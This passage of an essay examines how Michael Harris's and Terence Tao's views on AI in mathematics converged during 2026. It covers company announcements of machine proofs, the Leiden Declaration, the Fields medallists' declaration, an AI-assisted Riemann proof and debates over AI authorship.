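OpenAI's use of the remarks supports Harris better than the remarks themselves do. In the main text of its announcement, OpenAI (2026) quoted Gowers calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics" but left out his relief. It quoted Thomas Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught people something new. It skipped his next paragraph, in which he expected some specialists to be "a little disappointed with how little this tells us", and ended with his hopes for "other unseen wonders". The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems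 but didn't say how many the model had failed to solve. The companion paper on class field towers included the warnings, but few investors are likely to have read it.

Harris also mentions that, under new Nasdaq rules, very large companies enter the share indexes soon after they go public, and pension funds that track those indexes have to buy their shares. He means this as a reason for everyone with a pension to care about AI. But it also complicates his theory, because billions of dollars would reach AI companies even if their mathematical results impressed nobody.

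### Trainers, co-authors and employees

In late January 2026 a firm called Handshake AI emailed members of Harris's department, offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. Harris calls this "a textbook case of alienated labor". The results belong to the company that commissioned the project, and he presumes the experts never learn which company that is. They might earn a hundred or two hundred times as much as the people who tag images for under $2 an hour, but he thinks their relation to the finished product is the same.

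This objection is about ownership, since anonymous workers can't lend anyone their reputations. Their anonymity may still make a model look better, because it appears more independent when the public knows less about the experts behind it. Harris raises this possibility about Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that proved a theorem in algebraic geometry in March 2026. The article introducing Aletheia had twenty-eight authors, only a quarter of them mathematicians, and the company kept details of the training secret.

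Tony Feng, a mathematician with long experience of advanced models, thinks that people overestimate how much academics contribute to AI companies' models. He told Harris in a private message that most academics who collaborate with the companies are "merely providing feedback on the models" or working on side projects for fun. He added that he had not imparted any of his expertise when he trained models himself. Harris contrasted this with an answer from Claude, which described training on problems whose solutions a computer can check, and joked that only a philosopher-king with the power of subpoena could establish the truth. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can learn from automatic checks without a professor explaining anything, though somebody has to supply the problems. Feng's reply weakens the idea that academics are secretly building the models, but it doesn't settle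 whether they lend the companies credibility, because a company can quote a professor who has only given feedback.

Tao has worked with companies openly. He tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems with Javier Gómez-Serrano and two of the company's researchers. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite computer programs repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In March 2026 Tao took part in an event with OpenAI's Mark Chen, and in August about 40 mathematicians attended a meeting at OpenAI.

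Such contacts publicly associate a company with people whom other mathematicians trust, which Handshake's anonymous experts can't do. The contacts don't seem to have stopped Tao from criticising the companies. In September, Tao (2026) said in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he was proud to be among the first signatories of a declaration criticising them.

Jacob Tsimerman went further than any of these collaborators. He had been one of the nine commentators in May, and on 23 July, the day he received the Fields Medal, he said he would soon join OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he thinks AI has a considerable chance of causing human extinction. He supports a pause in AI development but doesn't expect one, so he would rather help to shape the technology than boycott it. A new Fields medallist is a prestigious recruit, but a company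 that wanted only an endorsement would probably have chosen someone less worried about its technology.

Money is one reason mathematicians leave for AI companies. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Alon said that first-rate mathematicians had also gone because "maybe this is where the action now is".

### Checking the companies' claims

The best reply to Harris is that somebody has to check the companies' claims. Andrew Blumberg, who helped organise a test called First Proof, told Harris that working mathematicians have reputations to protect, whereas machines can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs". In May, OpenAI's researchers approached Daniel Litt because he knew the number theory behind the counterexample, and he was soon convinced it was correct. If every outside expert had refused to check it, the public would have had only the company's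 word.

This justifies checking a proof, but not everything commentators add. A referee can confirm that an argument is correct without predicting the future of research. Mathematicians can also test the models on their own terms, as they did for First Proof by posing ten problems. In February, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed to have solved most of them. The organisers checked these claims without promoting the companies, criticising both for a lack of transparency and Google DeepMind in particular for "undisclosed human guidance".

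Companies can also publish the failures that Wood wanted to see. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. The agent therefore failed on the other 344. Bloom had compiled the problems for his own use and put them on a free website, which the companies then adopted as a benchmark. Quanta Magazine describes the resulting solutions as "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. Bloom's list is a good example of what Harris means by a gift economy, and it shows how easily a company can use what mathematicians give away.

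Harris would like mathematicians to use machines without using commercial AI products. At the end of his essay he points to a list of 170 papers on AI and mathematical discovery, kept by the number theorist Seewoo Lee. Swiss public funds supported one of these papers, which the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska co-wrote. For another, the researchers used a hundred-line machine-learning program written on a laptop. These projects show that mathematicians can use machine learning without lending their names to a company. They are less useful to a mathematician who needs a system as capable as the companies' best, but Harris cares more about understanding than about having the most capable system.

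He has also endorsed a much larger change. He closed his May post with a quotation from the policy analyst Amanda Ianthe Greene, who argues that because everyone's writing and research went into AI, everyone should own it and share the profits. When a reader called this communism, a reply on Silicon Reckoner cited the Alaska Permanent Fund, which gives the state's residents a share of its oil wealth.

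### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic applied to go public on 26 October 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of its mathematicians, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Harris had written in June that many mathematicians dreaded "a million-line proof" that would mark the defeat of human understanding. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

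Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A Lean version that appeared on 25 November has only 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer. The shorter one is well below the dreaded million lines, though a short formal proof can still be very hard to understand.

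Anthropic held the largest share sale in history before the most famous trophy in mathematics was won, which counts against the idea that trophies bring investment. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) is dated 19 November, the day before Alpöge released the proof, so the proof can't have brought in that money unless investors knew it was coming. Newsroom America, summarising a Newsweek article, says that investors sold the stock on its second day of trading, as the news came out. A single day's trading proves little, however, and earlier successes, such as the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July, may have helped the sale.

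Harris's claim about attention was better supported. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof at Cambridge, the audience "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Kit Yates discussed it on BBC radio. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates writes that he expects people to remember the proof as the point when it became clear that machines were better than people at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. This kind of prestige comes from ordinary public commentary, and mathematicians could not have prevented it by refusing to work with Anthropic.

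The company also depended much less on eminent experts to certify the result. In May, OpenAI had needed people who could follow the number theory. In November, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on Alpöge's code and announced the next day that every step was valid. They could do this without understanding the argument because they had free software and a library that volunteers had spent years building.

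Anthropic also had its own mathematicians. When Claude produced a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year, Anthropic had Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examine it. Alpöge guided the work on the full proof until, he said, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Mathematicians still control the official prize. The Clay Institute called the proof historic but is withholding the $1 million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Its rules require more than a computer check: mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must win broad acceptance. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument that gives people no insight isn't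 a proof. The prize is worth about one part in 81,000 of what Anthropic had just raised from investors, so the company can afford to wait.

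## How close did Harris and Tao come in 2026?

Harris and Tao both signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI, months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Harris helped write it, and Tao had endorsed it by 11 June 2026, nine days after its release. In September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a second declaration, which criticised AI companies far more directly than Tao had in 2024.

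### What the Leiden authors asked for

The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference on mechanization at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists attended. Harris writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that sixteen of them, himself included, began drafting the declaration at the end of the week and finished it eight months later. In Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), which reproduces the press release, he describes the authors' relations to AI as "extremely varied".

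The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each. Proofs give certainty and understanding, but AI can produce wrong arguments that look right. Authors take credit and responsibility for their results, but models often return other people's ideas without citing them. In principle nobody should need proprietary equipment to follow a proof, yet researchers without access to company systems may fall behind. Companies announce results in press releases on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Finally, mathematicians may lose their autonomy if they start choosing questions because machines can answer them.

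The authors ask mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to look for the human work behind a machine's ideas, and to withdraw from projects they judge harmful. They don't ask anyone to give up AI, but they suggest using a small, energy-efficient or non-proprietary system where one will do, even if the result takes longer. They want professional societies to support laboratories independent of industry and to find lawyers for researchers who negotiate with companies. They think governments should regulate the industry and pay for public computing.

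They ask less of companies. They want collaborations with mathematicians to meet the standards of academic research, and employees and contributors to be free to speak openly about company policy. The authors cannot enforce this, and they admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. One of them, Rodrigo Ochigame, considered the appeal to companies the most important part. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, he objects that AI developers use the work of mathematicians who never agreed to it.

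Harris had been making several of these demands since 2024, including those on energy and small models. Other passages suit Tao better. The text encourages mathematicians to give reviewers formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", despite Harris's own objections to formalizing research. It also welcomes contributors from outside the field, as Tao did when he promoted big math. Tao could therefore endorse the text without giving up his programme.

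### The Philadelphia congress

Tao repeated his endorsement in his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Harris, who was there to discuss the Declaration on a panel, called the endorsement "wholehearted". Tao had shown early versions of the lecture to Bryna Kra, one of the sixteen authors, and to Akshay Venkatesh, who helped organise the Leiden conference.

Tao asked his audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to consider what they would want from mathematics then. He divided problem-solving into stages. AI was already good at finding and checking proofs, but people still had to digest them and get the results into textbooks, where engineers and physicists look. He pointed out that AI had learned from those textbooks too. The Simons Foundation reports that he also urged mathematicians to set their own rules and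 "not let external actors define those for us".

This is close to Harris's question "who decides?". Yet Harris left Philadelphia complaining that the speakers had treated AI as a "massive exogenous force". He took the phrase from the journalist Kevin Hartnett, who had used it in June on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* to describe what was shaking a community that had long run itself. "Comrades!" Harris replied at the time, the force "has a name!" He then described the stock market, where SpaceX, which has an AI division, had just gone public and gained 19 per cent in a day. Harris predicted that the shaking would continue as long as it could "build market valuation".

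The complaint fits some of the speakers, such as Geordie Williamson, who gave a public lecture and sat on a panel with Tao. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), Williamson describes recent progress as "surprising and confronting" and says it is hard to predict how mathematics will adapt. He describes AI advancing and mathematicians adjusting, but doesn't mention anyone making decisions about either. The complaint fits Tao less well, since the "external actors" he refers to are people or organisations that make decisions. But he wanted to limit their influence on mathematics, whereas Harris also wants to know how they came to control so much money and computing power.

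Harris noted that every member of Tao's panel had signed the Declaration except Bogdan Georgiev of Google DeepMind, and concluded that the industry was hostile to it. By 31 July no signatory had listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, which lends his conclusion some support. But several people from Axiom and one from Harmonic, which both build AI for mathematics, had signed.

### Can an AI be an author?

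In Philadelphia Harris disagreed more sharply with Thomas Hales. The Leiden authors say that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Hales shared an objection to this that Timothy Gowers had raised in a blog post. Gowers imagined a future AI that reads the literature, picks problems and solves them, with formal proofs that leave no serious doubt about correctness. He argued that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers and Hales both thought an AI was already the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample.

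Harris answers that reason alone can't settle the question, because authorship is a social convention. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Michel Foucault and takes his examples from the historian Peter Galison's work on physics. In 1988 the collaboration behind a detector at Stanford decided to list every physicist in the group as an author on every physics paper, and to include the engineers on the first. In 1994 a collaboration at Fermilab required authors to contribute twelve hours a week. Tao would need similar rules for big math, whether people or AI supplied the proofs.

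Harris's own rule is that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, the blocks would not be its author. He also mentions the Union Carbide tank that leaked poisonous gas at Bhopal. Nobody suggested blaming the tank, though courts spent decades deciding who was responsible.

The Bhopal example is a good argument about responsibility, because a court can't usefully punish a tank or a language model, but it is less convincing about credit. Falling blocks produce a proof by accident, whereas OpenAI's model produced one because people had given it the problem. Readers may want to know where the idea came from even if the model intended nothing. OpenAI similarly says that claiming human authorship for a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent how people and machines contributed.

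A journal could largely satisfy both sides by naming the people who answer for a paper and stating that an AI found the proof. The Leiden text already asks for such disclosure. Gowers's case would remain difficult if nobody understood the proof well enough to answer for it, but Tao's August rule against publishing what one can't explain would keep that paper out of the journal. On this question Tao is closer to Harris than to his old collaborator Gowers.

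### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts that mathematicians at OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on the morning of 8 September. A quarrel over credit had started before the announcement. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI says it never saw that work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations.

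Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Tao as saying that the mere rumour of someone's work on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten it". Tao feared that mathematicians would respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science". It would also undermine what Harris calls the gift economy of mathematics.

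Tao also had second thoughts about his dealings with OpenAI. He had appeared in one of its promotional videos a few months earlier, and on 9 September he wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett quotes Tao's complaint that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". Harris had accused mathematicians of lending AI companies their credibility, and this regret is the closest Tao has come to accepting the charge.

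The medallists published their declaration on 11 September, after about a week of discussion. Tao regretted that they hadn't had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had. The medallists call the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". AI safety researchers usually use "misaligned" for a system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but the medallists apply it to the developers themselves. Much of the declaration resembles what Harris had already written.

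| Subject | Harris, before September 2026 | The medallists, 11 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of mathematics | "to expand human understanding" | "conceptual understanding and insight" |
| Use of earlier work | "theft of intellectual property" (Ted Chiang's phrase, which Harris adopts) | "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" |
| Why companies solve famous problems | To gain prestige and raise their market value | To use the problems "as a benchmark" |
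| Students | AI stunts their cognitive development | Training should develop understanding as well as answers |
| Who decides what happens | "a tiny caste" of rich and powerful people | "the humans in control of this new technology" |
| Energy, exploited labour, weapons and surveillance | Objects to all of them | No mention |

Harris and Tao come closest to agreeing on who will determine AI's effect on mathematics. The medallists write that whether AI helps or destroys mathematics will depend largely on the decisions of the people who control it. This answers Harris's objection to treating AI as an exogenous force, although the medallists don't describe those people as rich or dangerous.

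Harris and the medallists are furthest apart on money. The medallists say nothing about share sales or investors, and they don't call for regulation. They object to companies for damaging mathematics and, by extension, other intellectual work, whereas Harris would have objected to the same companies even if they had left mathematics alone. The medallists are also much more hopeful than Harris usually is, writing that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study". Harris does not appear to have published a response to the declaration.

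### The people who didn't sign

The medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The Leiden Declaration had gathered about 3,300 in two months.

Gowers, a Fields medallist, signed neither. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He says some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, and others do the reverse. He considers himself closer to the first group and didn't want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong.

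He acknowledges that his opening story supports the medallists. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by listing the gaps between successive cubes, which begin 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences between those gaps are 6, 12 and 18, which rise by 6 each time. He never proved the theorem, but he understood polynomials better when he met them later. Even a child who cared only about the theorem would have missed this by asking a machine for the proof.

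Gowers also disclosed that OpenAI gives him early access to some models and free use of its most expensive ones, but has never paid him. He hoped readers wouldn't dismiss his views because of these contacts. Tao reposted the essay on his own blog.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was blunter, predicting that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have revised their idea of understanding before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully understand. He thinks a "village of mathematicians" can interpret what AI produces in the same way. Perhaps it can, but the classification took decades, and the medallists were objecting to the pace. Nguyen's argument would be stronger if companies waited for mathematicians to catch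 up.

### Tao's "Math 2.0"

Tao continued to see a role for AI in mathematics after September. On 9 October he gave a public lecture at Caltech that he had planned more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", nearly the title of the article Harris reviewed in 2024. He changed the talk substantially in response to events and renamed it. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) blames the current state of the subject on an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". He would rather use AI to sustain the community of mathematicians and to help their understanding guide how people apply mathematics.

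His August essay lists projects that might serve this purpose, including a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, a registry of formalized proofs and a database of the best known constants in optimization problems. Harris could support the video journal without changing his views, but the registry would be harder for him to accept.

Tao still uses AI heavily, and he has an AI maintain an online summary of his views on the subject. Peter Scholze, who endorsed both declarations, told the Leiden group that he thinks about mathematics without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. The declarations drew support from people who agree on what mathematics is for, even where their working habits are almost opposite.

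In late September Tao also published a guest post, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, by Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA. Sahai (2026) thinks that AI already produces "beautiful new ideas" and that research mathematicians will soon learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. He compares them to fellow students who could follow the material but needed much longer, most of whom gave up on research. These are Sahai's views, but his title suits Tao's programme, since large numbers of machine proofs would require many more people to digest them.

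Tao was still optimistic in November, when he spoke about Math 2.0 to a packed hall at Harvard and gave students advice. Harvard FAS's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he called the future "quite bright". The article appeared on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, so Tao was probably not commenting on the proof.

### "Cry for help"

Journalists had already cast Tao as an evangelist for AI. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026), an extract in Quanta Magazine from Hartnett's book about Lean, is subtler than its headline. It describes Tao as wanting more people to work together, with machines later offering a way to do it. The extract covers the long exchanges on the blog Tao started in 2007 and Gowers's 2009 proposal for "massively collaborative mathematics". The headline appeared on 8 June, the same month that Tao endorsed the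 Leiden Declaration.

By September, Howlett was writing about a "rather sudden change of heart" among eminent mathematicians, including Tao. The regret over the advertisement was new, but in March Tao had already compared the technological elite to railway barons.

Harris was more bothered by the coverage of the Declaration. In Boston Review he had already accused *Science* and *Nature* of repeating industry talking points about the coming defeat of human mathematicians. *Science* then called the Declaration a "public cry for help", a host of *Hard Fork* called it "a very worried document", and the Swedish newspaper *Dagens ETC* used the headline "Mathematical AI Panic". Harris thinks such language insults the authors and, worse, lets readers pity them for fearing defeat by a machine while ignoring their charges against the companies. He says at least some of the authors were driven by outrage,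 disgust and indignation.

Ochigame's interview with the New York Times supports him. Asked whether mathematicians were trying to save an obsolete profession, Ochigame said he worried that a handful of corporations would impose an impoverished view of mathematics and destroy the institutions that let it flourish, not that technology would ever make the subject obsolete.

But mathematicians expressed the worry themselves. In the press release that Silicon Reckoner carried, Ilka Agricola of the International Mathematical Union said her committee was "deeply worried" and that mathematics "as we know and love it is at stake!" Harris wrote in his Columbia column that mathematicians were watching AI with "fascination as well as foreboding". He is right that the signatories mostly feared what companies might do to mathematics, not that a machine might be cleverer than they are, but "very worried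 document" is still a fair description.

Harris also objects that the press presented the Declaration as a reaction to OpenAI's unit distance result. The Declaration's authors had discussed the release date for more than a month and didn't know that OpenAI's announcement was coming. Nearly every article mentioned the result, and most of those began with it. The authors had made it easy to link the two, though, because their press release used the result as an example of what troubled them.

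It is hard to tell whether the language of fear did any harm. It didn't stop mathematicians from signing, but Harris was more concerned about everyone else. The companies' critics could reasonably prefer the Economist article that Tao (2026) linked to on Mastodon when he announced the medallists' declaration. According to the article's web address, top mathematicians were "outraged" by OpenAI's methods, and outrage was the first of the emotions Harris had named in June.

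Other reports of fear rested on little evidence. In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) describe the August meeting at OpenAI as "mostly pretty glum", but the meeting was off the record and they were guessing from articles by mathematicians. They thought the gloom was premature because AI was "nowhere near as capable" as experienced mathematicians. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof eleven days after Schneier posted the essay on his blog.

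The press also describes mathematicians as divided. Allison builds his article around Tsimerman's move to OpenAI, which one professor insulted off the record. The division is real, as Gowers's fear of a "bitterly divided" community shows, but this coverage does not place Harris and Tao on opposite sides of it. A June news report, *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, quotes Harris as saying that the industry's "commercial logic" is "antithetical to the values of mathematics". Howlett quotes Tao making a milder version of the same complaint. No outlet appears to have set the two men directly against each other, and Tao does not appear to have publicly answered Harris's criticism of him.
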